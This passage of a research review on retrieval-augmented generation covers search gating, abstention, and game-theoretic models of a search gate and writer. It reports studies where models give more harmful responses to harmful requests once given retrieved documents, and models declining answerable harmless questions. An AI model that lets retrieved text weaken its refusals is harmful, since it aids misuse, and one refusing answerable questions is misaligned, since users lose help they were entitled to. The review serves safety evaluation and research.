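The revised version also changes the metric, which now measures agreement only among passages with clearly more than an equal share of the influence. Higher scores now mean more agreement. Correct answers were more than twice as likely as wrong ones to score above 0.5 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers. Agreement is therefore correlated with accuracy, but this may be because easy questions produce both a good top passage and a correct answer.

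### Why better retrieval can still improve the answer

Although writers often pass over the top result, *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of the search can still matter a great deal. The study connected 15 search systems to four pipelines that write reports. The systems used five basic search methods, each alone or with one of two rerankers. Every pipeline used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its writer.

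They measured coverage in nuggets, which are single pieces of information that a complete answer should contain. A nugget counted only if the report also cited a document that contained it. They compared each report's coverage with several measures of the search results. One of these, α-nDCG, is higher when documents with new nuggets appear near the top.

The table gives the correlations for a task with 19 requests for reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian news. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

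| Pipeline | α-nDCG, averages of the 15 systems | α-nDCG, single topics | Relevance, single topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

For the simplest pipeline, which searches once and writes from the top 50 documents, search quality was a good early indicator of the report's coverage. With other coverage measures, the correlation rose as high as 0.88. The correlation was much weaker for LangGraph, which looks for gaps in what it has found and writes new queries to fill them. LangGraph's coverage was 0.559 with one fairly weak search system and 0.532 with a much stronger one. None of these correlations is very precise, because there were only 15 systems and many of them shared components.

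The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a report needs six facts, and the first and fourth passages contain the same three. A writer that relies on the fourth and ignores the first shows both failures that Randl and colleagues describe, but the report can still include all three facts. If a better search then adds a passage with the other three, coverage can double even though the writer still ignores the first passage. Even a writer that chose passages at random would tend to cover more facts when the passages contained more of them.

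Samuel and colleagues also kept the writer fixed while they changed the search, so their results don't show how well another writer would use the same documents. Their writer was much larger than either of the two Randl and colleagues used, and a report has more room for several sources than an answer limited to 200 words. Ignoring a passage does the most harm when it is the only one with the answer, as the first passage was in the *May* example. For questions like that, a search system's high average coverage is weak evidence that the writer will answer correctly.

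A gate also has to decide about one question at a time, and the evidence that relevance can help is weaker at that level. Relevance had a correlation of 0.85 with the simplest pipeline's coverage when the researchers compared the averages of whole search systems, but only 0.14 for single topics. Relevance could therefore help a developer choose a search engine without helping a gate decide whether a particular search was useful. It worked better on a second benchmark with short questions, where the correlation for single topics was 0.35. Even these figures may make the measures look more useful than they are, since some topics are probably easier both to search and to write about.

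In a test with video, better search coincided with more accurate articles but lower coverage. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the events, prominent ones from 2015 to 2023, so retrieval mainly served to check what it would have written anyway.

### When retrieved text contradicts stored knowledge

The video model's stored knowledge was probably mostly right. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested what happens when a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the text it is given. The study gave five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash) false information about 450 facts from PopQA. For each fact, one confidently worded sentence gave a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. For one little-known film, the sentence named David Nutter as the director instead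 of Gus Trikonis.

Each model first answered the question without seeing the false sentence. In one condition, it then saw the sentence and the question in a fresh conversation. In another, the conversation began with the model's own earlier answer. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

In a fresh conversation, Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. When the conversation included the model's own earlier answer, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Being told that a source disagreed may have contributed to the drop. In these conversations, all five models gave the false answer less often when the subject was better known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama gave it for 84.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% of the most-viewed ones.

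The prompt's instructions had an even larger effect. Models instructed to answer only from the document followed the false sentence nearly every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

The experiment used a single false sentence, which is much simpler than a page of search results, and it measured deference more than accuracy. A writer that follows almost any text will do well if the search returns accurate text. The comparison also suggests that when one model both decides whether to search and writes the answer, drafting before searching may make it more likely to keep its draft, as in the second condition. However, the experiment didn't test search agents.

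Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models keep their stored answer or follow text that contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata compares two of them. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 experiment by Jian Xie and colleagues, they followed the text about 96% of the time. Longpre's group had swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, which left other details that still fitted the right name. Xie's group had used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. On this account, coherent text misleads models more easily.

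Even irrelevant text may interfere with a model's stored knowledge. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models given an unrelated passage did not use their stored answer in more than 60% of cases. This fits poorly with the finding that random passages do no harm, though differences in models and prompts may explain the discrepancy.

It is also hard to predict when a passage will change a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reviews experiments that included facts which change over time or are in dispute. How changeable a fact was predicted whether a passage would persuade the model better than the fact's popularity, which some earlier systems had used to guide retrieval. Changeable facts were harder to update, which is a problem for a gate because they are among the best reasons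 to search. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite pattern on PopQA, whose facts are mostly stable. There, popularity predicted whether a model would resist a passage, and the number of edits to the fact's Wikidata entry did not.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between retrieved text and a model's stored knowledge did little harm in tasks that need hardly any knowledge but substantially impaired performance in knowledge-intensive ones. Encouraging models to rely on the text could help, but it did harm when stored knowledge should have taken priority, so it is not a general solution. The paper warns that stored knowledge may also bias a model used as a judge, which could distort some measurements of how well writers use text.

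### What the gate would need to know about the writer

These results help explain why $p_w(x,1)$, the writer's chance of answering correctly with search, is so hard to estimate. Let $s$ be the chance that the retrieved text contains what the answer needs. Let $u$ be the writer's chance of a correct answer when it does, and $v$ its chance when it doesn't. Then

$$p_w(x,1) = s\,u + (1-s)\,v$$

The writer lowers $u$ when it ignores evidence and lowers $v$ when the retrieved text distracts it. When the writer should abstain, $v$ may be especially low, because the retrieved text can prompt it to give a definite answer.

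Suppose, with invented numbers, that two writers each answer a type of question correctly 70% of the time without search, and that search finds supporting text 60% of the time. With supporting text, both are correct 95% of the time ($u = 0.95$). Without it, the first writer is easily distracted by bad passages ($v = 0.40$), so searching raises its overall accuracy only to 73%. The second usually ignores them ($v = 0.65$) and reaches 83%. If a search is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, the gate should trigger a search only for the second writer. The decision can therefore depend entirely on how a writer handles bad passages. *RAGGED* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from tests with naturally retrieved text, finding that the writer's robustness to noise was the main factor in how stable a system was.

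None of these quantities is usually available to the gate. It runs before the passages are retrieved, so it can only estimate $s$. The writer's uncertainty doesn't indicate $u$ or $v$ either, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that search triggers based on that uncertainty can misfire, wasting computation or leaving out evidence the answer needs.

According to *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues), most benchmarks score the whole system and seldom isolate how the writer uses documents. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluations rarely test real-world noise or conflicts between stored and retrieved knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Caldas Velasquez and de Souza) did vary the noise in the passages for 13 models on a journalistic question-answering benchmark,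 and found that open models of about 70 billion parameters tolerated it as well as the best closed ones. Such results can help a developer choose a writer, but they are averages over many questions, while a gate that decides whether to search needs an estimate for each question.

Measuring how much each passage influences the answer while the system runs is also impractical. In Randl and colleagues' timing test, answering a question and attributing the answer to ten passages took about 28 seconds on average, and the result comes too late to inform the decision to search. A component that filters passages before they reach the writer could raise $v$, but the gate's estimates would then have to cover the writer and the filter together.

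A developer could estimate $u$ and $v$ in advance by giving the writer some passages that contain the answer and others that don't. The results for passages without the answer might partly carry over to other writers, because passages that distract one model tend to distract others. But the developer would need to recheck the estimates whenever the prompt changed, given how much a single instruction altered the behaviour of Jeripity Venkata's five models.

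## Abstentions and refusals that are lost when search is added

Retrieved text can lead a model to answer when it should abstain, and several studies have found that models abstain less often when they can search. Other studies have found a similar drop in *refusals*, where a model declines a request because answering it could cause harm.

### Questions that have no answer

Xie and colleagues, who supplied the example about the president in 2075, built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something the answer depends on ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). They matched these with answerable questions of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, so that models couldn't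 rely on superficial cues.

Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, a model could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times, or not at all. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% without the tool to 68.8% with it, while correct abstentions on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these relative changes as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%, which are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The 54.7% figure looks slightly too high, because the nine models' individual rates average 53.6%, which would make the fall 5.9 points.

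More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The table gives abstention rates by type of question. The two right-hand columns leave out Hermes3-3B and are not from the paper.

| Type of question | No search, nine models | Search, nine models | No search, eight models | Search, eight models |
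|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

On questions like the one about 2075, the eight other models abstained about as often with search as without it. On the other two types, more of the models abstained less often when search was added. The Georgia question, which Kim also used, illustrates one reason. Even good pages about both places don't indicate which one the user meant.

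Whether the search tool helps overall depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable, $u$. The tool changes the share of correct responses by $13.3(1-u) - 5.9u$ points, which is positive when $u$ is below about 0.69. If answering an unanswerable question is three times as bad as getting an answerable one wrong, the limit falls to about 0.43. For most users, the share is probably far lower than that, so on these figures the tool is worth having if its cost is ignored.

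### The cost of extra searches

Xie and colleagues also varied the maximum number of searches for one model, o4-mini, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the first few. Overall accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. Abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

To measure cost, the researchers defined Tokens Per Correctness, or TPC:

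$$\mathrm{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \big(g_q + \lambda x_q + \mu |S_q|\big)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $x_q$ is the number it reads, and $|S_q|$ is the number of searches. The weights are $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\mu = 500$, so a search counts as much as 500 generated tokens. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Average TPC doubled from 382 without search to 765 with it, and a "deep research" version of o4-mini reached about 38,900. For most models, the weighted total of tokens and searches was highest when they failed to abstain, because they kept searching for something that didn't exist.

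The value of $\mu$ is questionable. At the prices the paper cites, $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. TPC therefore probably understates the cost of searching, but it can still rank systems that search about equally often.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, but abstention fell by only 1.2 points. That difference is about seven questions, which is too few to show that reasoning itself makes a model worse at abstaining.

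The source of the text mattered more. In a test of six of the models, a noisy collection of web text without Wikipedia pages replaced Wikipedia. TPC rose to 3.6 times its former level as the models searched repeatedly, but abstention hardly changed (50.1%, compared with 50.2%). Live web search produced the most correct answers, 72.3%, and the fewest correct abstentions, 46.5%. So a better search engine may increase both the gain on answerable questions and the loss on unanswerable ones.

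One likely reason models abstain less with search is that people mostly write about what they know, so few retrieved documents indicate that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had a model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% indicated that there was no answer. The rest seemed to support one. Models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of it indicated there was none. This comparison can't show how much of the difference the documents caused, because models can more easily recognise a well-known unsolved problem as unanswerable, and such a problem is also more likely to have pages that call it unsolved. In a more direct test, the researchers added ten synthetic documents for each question, all indicating that it had no answer, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points.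 They suspect that the added documents ranked too low in the results or that other documents outweighed them.

Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the six models that abstaining was acceptable raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%. Giving them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%, and having them first assess whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%. Each method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points and also lowered TPC. Without search or special instructions, the same models had abstained about 52% of the time, so a prompt can more than offset the average loss from adding search. The same prompt might also raise abstention without search, in which case some of the gap between the two settings would remain.

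### When the search misses the answer

Search can also fail to find an answer that exists. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a system can check for sufficiency while it is running, without a reference answer.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage saying that the room was at CERN is sufficient, even if the story is false. A passage explaining what causes a 404 error is relevant but insufficient. Contradictory or inconclusive text is also insufficient. Given the definition of sufficiency and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-text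 pairs.

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less with retrieved text than without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, because that is the set on which Gemini abstained from every question without retrieval. The retrieved text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of FreshQA questions, so many of the lost abstentions should have become correct answers.

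Search can help newer models correctly answer many questions on which they would otherwise abstain. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions meant to lie outside their stored knowledge. Without search, accuracy was 19% to 39%, largely because the models often abstained. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok answered 84% to 86% of the questions correctly and still abstained on about 12%.

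Fewer abstentions are therefore harmful only where wrong answers replace them. The table shows how five models in Joren and colleagues' study responded to the 115 hand-labelled questions, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without.

| Model | Abstained, sufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
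| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Every model abstained much more often when the text was insufficient, so all of them detected the difference to some extent. But Claude's rate of wrong answers rose from 3.2% to 36.5%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. These results also don't show what the models would have done without any text. Rashtchian and Juan make that comparison for Gemma, whose rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure seems to cover only the questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient, and those may be harder, so the rise probably exaggerates the effect of the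 text.

### Choosing when to answer

Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many correct answers. On three larger datasets, the strongest models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text. Sometimes the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases it combined a fact from the text, such as the name of an actress in a film, with stored knowledge, such as the role she had played on television.

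Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. Let $m$ be 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, and let $h$ be the model's own estimate of the chance that it is right. A logistic regression, fitted to earlier answers, predicts the chance that an answer is wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_0 + a_1 h + a_2 m)}}$$

The system withholds the answer if this chance exceeds a limit that the developer sets. A strict limit suits medical questions, where a wrong answer is harmful, and a looser one suits creative work. A smaller model with 24 billion parameters supplied the sufficiency labels to save computation.

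The researchers measured the share of questions answered (*coverage*) and the share of those answers that were correct (*selective accuracy*). For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by over 5 points at about 70% coverage, compared with using confidence alone. That is three or four more correct answers for every 70 given. Gemma gained over 10 points on the same dataset when it answered only the questions it was surest about. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label added nothing and the fitted weight $a_2$ was zero.

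Training the writer to abstain did not work as well. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. The model's abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to between 1.2% and 2.2%, depending on which examples they changed. Training on the original answers alone reduced the rate to zero, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 80%.

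### Where a sufficiency check falls short

A passage with a convincing false answer is sufficient by this definition. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on such passages, made by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), instructing the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising, because if the rest of the passage fits, a model can notice the error only by comparing it with stored knowledge or another source.

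The label also treats sufficiency as all or nothing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* looks at questions with several parts, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. It also describes a newer benchmark with five grades of evidence. Models tested on it answered too readily when sources conflicted.

Pushing a writer towards abstention can also go too far. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models abstained even though the text contained enough to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 25.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 21.3%, compared with 12.0% for a large Qwen3 reasoning model. A gate that searched more would do little for these cases, since the text already contained the evidence.

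Google has since used the check to decide when to search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a system that runs another, more specific search when the check finds the text insufficient. The system correctly answered 90.1% of the 824 questions in a benchmark, many of which need several steps, but they give no abstention rate. Searching again makes sense if a company's files contain the answer somewhere. If a question has no answer, the check would keep triggering searches, and more searching reduced abstention in o4-mini.

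### Harmful requests and harmless documents

For a harmful request, the right response is the same whether or not the documents contain an answer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 5,592 harmful requests across 16 categories of risk in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. Each model responded to each request once without documents, once with five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and instructions to use only those, and once with instructions to use both the paragraphs and its own knowledge. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

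Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe responses when they were given documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it went from being vulnerable in seven of the 16 risk categories to all of them. It made little difference whether the instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge.

Unsafe documents explain only part of this. Of the retrieved sets, 94.7% were classed as safe, yet with these sets Llama-3-8B still responded unsafely 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o 11.4%, compared with 3.6% without documents. When a set included an unsafe document, the rates were 31.5% and 38.3%. Such sets were riskier but rare, so 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came with safe sets.

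Some of the "safe" sets may not have been entirely safe, because the researchers counted a document as unsafe only if two judge models both flagged it, though they checked a sample by hand and considered the rule effective. They also looked at how harmless text could lead to a harmful response. Sometimes the model used the information for another purpose, such as drawing on a document about countering climate-change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. In other cases it added harmful details from stored knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents.

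The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest, with 0.7% of its responses unsafe when it was given safe documents. Zephyr, which had no safety training, was unsafe in more than a third of cases with or without documents. Gemma-7B seemed to become slightly safer, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so at least part of its apparent safety came from being unable to use the documents.

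### A test with controlled documents

An and colleagues let a search engine choose the documents, so they couldn't vary relevance and content separately. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves. They gave five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They tested each model with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with a set on the same topic that didn't, and with a random set on safe topics. The table shows how often the responses contained an accurate answer.

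| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety judges also voted on whether each response was harmful. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates but followed a similar pattern. All five models were most harmful when the documents included the answer and least harmful with random documents. Compared with having no documents, documents on the same topic left the harm rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral roughly the same or lower, raised Phi's very low rate slightly, and made Qwen clearly worse.

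This supports An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can lead to unsafe responses, but only for some models. Llama-3-8B became much less safe with safe documents in their study, while Llama 3.1 8B did not in the newer one. The studies used different models, questions and ways of choosing documents, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible. The newer study controls the documents better, but it is much smaller and ran each test once. Its judges also disagreed quite often, with chance-corrected agreement between pairs ranging from 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

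Both studies found that models that were safer without retrieval tended to be safer with it, though Qwen was an exception. It ranked third of five for safety without documents, and last when the documents contained the answer or were on the same topic. A developer who chose Qwen based on an ordinary safety test would have been misled about its safety with retrieval.

### Why retrieved text might have this effect

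The simplest explanation is that long prompts weaken behavior that a model learned from short ones. Random documents also lengthen the prompt, yet they made all five models safer, which counts against length as the main cause. But many of the refusals with random documents came from a lack of information. Phi rejected one harmful question as inappropriate when it had no documents, but with random ones it replied only that they didn't mention the subject. Length could still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, while irrelevant documents make it more likely to decline for lack of information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which concluded that the loss of safety depends little on what the search returns.

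Another possibility is that text on a dangerous topic prompts the model to bring up related information from its stored knowledge. Comparing its answers with documents on the same topic to its answers without documents tests this fairly directly, and the effect appeared mainly in Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a request when it had no documents. Given related documents, it said they lacked the information, then supplied some anyway. Given random documents, it said only that they lacked the information.

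An and colleagues suspect that the task also matters. Safety training mostly teaches models to respond to a request on its own, whereas with retrieval they must extract and combine information from sources. Neither study isolates the effect of the task. One way to do so would be to supply the documents without the instruction to answer from them.

Joren and colleagues suggest that models may abstain less because any retrieved text makes them more confident. Xie and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, since adding text from their noisy collection left abstention almost unchanged. Text that looks like an answer seems to do more harm than text in general, which fits the earlier finding that distracting passages are worse than random ones.

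The wording of the conversation also affects how often models abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that neither supported nor refuted a claim. When the model's side of the conversation had already stated the claim confidently, Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often than with no such statement, and gpt-oss 6.7 points less. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, but the user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may have prompted it to say it couldn't. The drop in abstentions after the model's own earlier statement is another reason to be wary of drafting an answer before searching.

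### What a gate could change

Most of these comparisons show what happens when search is always on. Joren and colleagues, An and colleagues, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser all gave the writer documents for every question in their retrieval conditions, so the systems never decided whether to search. Xie and colleagues let the models decide. Six of them averaged only 0.62 searches per correct response (0.36 would have been enough), so on many questions "with search" must have meant that the tool was available but unused.

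This makes the loss of abstention harder to interpret. Suppose the gate searches for a share $r$ of the unanswerable questions, and the writer abstains on a share $a_1$ of those and a share $a_0$ of the rest. The overall rate is

$$a = (1-r)\,a_0 + r\,a_1$$

If searches run on 40% of questions ($r = 0.4$) and the tool has no effect when unused, an overall fall of 6 points means a fall of 15 points on the questions where a search ran. But the gate may trigger searches on the questions where the model was already least likely to abstain, and having the tool may itself change the writer's behaviour. To separate these effects, a study would have to keep the writer fixed, change how the gate is rewarded or penalised for searching, and check the questions on which the gate's decision changed. None of the four main studies does this. Limiting the number of searches comes closest, but unlike a penalty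 for unsafe queries, a limit doesn't change the gate's incentives.

Lost refusals and lost abstentions also call for different gates. Llama-3-8B refused nearly all harmful requests when it had no documents, so a gate could let the writer respond first and search only if it didn't refuse. Skipping the search after an abstention would be a mistake. GPT-5 mini and Grok could answer most of the questions outside their stored knowledge once they searched, so "I don't know" is often a good reason to search. To use abstentions well, a gate would have to determine whether only the writer lacks the answer or nobody has it.

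## The search gate and the writer as players in a game

Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how the writer treats the retrieved text, and how the writer should treat it depends on when the gate searches. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and their payoffs. The gate can search or not. The writer can check the evidence before it answers, for instance by comparing its draft with the retrieved text, or answer without checking.

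A *best response* is the action that gives a player its highest payoff when the other player's action stays the same. The earlier rule for the gate, to search when $p_w(x,1) - p_w(x,0) > c$, is a best response to a fixed writer $w$. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither can raise its own payoff by changing its action alone. A player's *deviation gain*, as Hao and colleagues call it, is the most it could gain by changing its action alone. In an equilibrium all deviation gains are zero, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

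There seems to be no published game between the search gate and the writer, apart from a searcher-generator game used in training, which is discussed later. The closest other example is probably *The Consensus Game* (2023), in which one role of a language model generates answers, another judges whether they are correct, and an algorithm looks for an approximate equilibrium between the two. Neither role decides whether to search, so the two games below are invented illustrations.

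### A game with a shared goal

Suppose the gate and the writer receive the same payoff, which is the system's accuracy minus 0.1 for each action taken. Accuracy is 0.9 if the gate searches and the writer checks. If the gate searches and the writer doesn't check, accuracy falls to 0.45 because some passages mislead the writer. This is slightly below the 0.5 that the writer achieves from stored knowledge. Checking without a search leaves accuracy at 0.5, since there is no retrieved text to check against.

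| | Writer checks | Writer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate searches** | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Gate doesn't search** | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Searching and checking together is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.70. If only the gate stopped searching, the payoff would fall to 0.40, and if only the writer stopped checking, it would fall to 0.35. Doing neither is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0.50. If only the gate started searching, the payoff would fall to 0.35, and if only the writer started checking, it would fall to 0.40. The gate and the writer can therefore be stuck 0.20 below the best outcome even though they have the same goal.

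A development team could easily end up there. An engineer who tests the gate with a writer that never checks will find that searching lowers the score, and will turn search off. A colleague who tests a checking step with a gate that never searches will find that the step wastes computation, and will remove it. Both results are correct for the system as it stands, but the team can discover the 0.70 only by changing both parts in the same test.

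Cheaper searches don't solve this. If searching were free, a search without a check would still score only 0.45.

The parts can also act on only some questions. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the gate searches and $q$ the share on which the writer checks, with the two chosen independently. The average payoff is

$$V(p,q) = 0.5 - 0.15p - 0.10q + 0.45pq$$

More searching raises $V$ when $q$ is above 1/3, and more checking raises it when $p$ is above 2/9. The equilibrium developers reach therefore depends on where the system starts. If both shares start at a half, raising either one increases $V$, and developers can keep increasing it this way until the system always searches and checks. If both start at a tenth, lowering either one increases $V$, until the system does neither.

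In the formal analysis in *DICE* (2026), a study of teams of language models, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds if a learning procedure keeps selecting the worse of two equilibria with some minimum probability. This holds even if the players are at an equilibrium in every round. In the shared-goal game, selecting "neither" in half of 1,000 rounds would lose 100 points in total. *DICE* reports that language-model teams also persistently select worse equilibria in experiments.

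### A game with private costs

Now suppose accuracy is 0.3 when neither part acts, and each action adds 0.3. Each part's payoff is the accuracy, minus 0.4 if that part acts. This might happen in a company where one team pays for searches and another is responsible for response times, so that each team considers only its own burden. In the table, the gate's payoff comes first.

| | Writer checks | Writer doesn't check |
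|---|---|---|
| **Gate searches** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| **Gate doesn't search** | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |

A part that acts gains 0.3 from extra accuracy but loses 0.4 by acting, so its payoff falls by 0.1 whatever the other part does. The only equilibrium is for neither part to act, which gives each part 0.3, although each would get 0.5 if both acted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the shared-goal game, changing both parts at once doesn't produce a lasting improvement, because either part can then raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 by no longer acting.

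Accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which is worse for the user, but whether the outcome is inefficient depends on $B$, the value of a correct answer in the same units as the costs. The two actions together add $0.6B$ and cost 0.8, so they are worthwhile only if $B$ is above about 1.33. The table counts the same correct answer once for each part, for a total value of 2, so by that measure the outcome is inefficient. A controller who valued the answer at 1 and bore both costs would also choose neither action. The choice of welfare measure, which the next section discusses, therefore matters even in this simple game.

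### When the writer can see what the gate did

So far, the gate and the writer have each chosen without information about the other's choice. In a running system, the gate moves first, and the writer's prompt usually shows whether the gate searched, since it contains passages only if the gate did. *Backward induction* solves such a game by starting with the last move, which here is the writer's.

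Suppose that in the shared-goal game the gate moves first and the writer sees its choice. If the gate searches, the writer gets 0.70 by checking and 0.35 by not checking, so it checks. If the gate doesn't search, the writer gets 0.40 by checking and 0.50 by not checking, so it doesn't check. The gate is therefore choosing between 0.70 and 0.50, and it searches. This order of play rules out the bad outcome, in which the gate doesn't search and the writer doesn't check.

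The order of moves doesn't help in the private-cost game. After a search, the writer gets 0.5 by checking and 0.6 by not checking. Without a search, it gets 0.2 by checking and 0.3 by not checking. The writer therefore never checks, so the gate gets 0.2 by searching and 0.3 by not searching. The order of moves can help when the rewards also change. Hao and colleagues describe a framework called MAC-SPGG, in which language-model agents contribute to a common result one after another. Its designers prove that, with suitably chosen rewards, cooperation by all the agents can be an equilibrium.

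The repair of the shared-goal game relies on backward induction, which requires the writer to respond well to a search even if no search ever happens. Training may not produce such a writer. A gate that never searches and a writer that never checks are still in a Nash equilibrium of the game with ordered moves, because the writer loses nothing by handling searches badly if it never receives one. A writer trained alongside such a gate would see no retrieved text, so it could not learn to check it. Forcing the gate to search on some training questions would give the writer a chance to learn.

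### The theory of teams

The shared-goal game is a small example of what economists call a team problem. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) is an early statement of the theory, which Marschak and Roy Radner developed together. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The theory is about who should decide what, who should know what, and which rules the members should then follow.

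In question answering, the gate has the question but not the passages, and the writer has the passages but usually not the gate's estimate of how likely they were to help. So even with identical payoffs, each part needs a rule that works well given the other's information and behavior.

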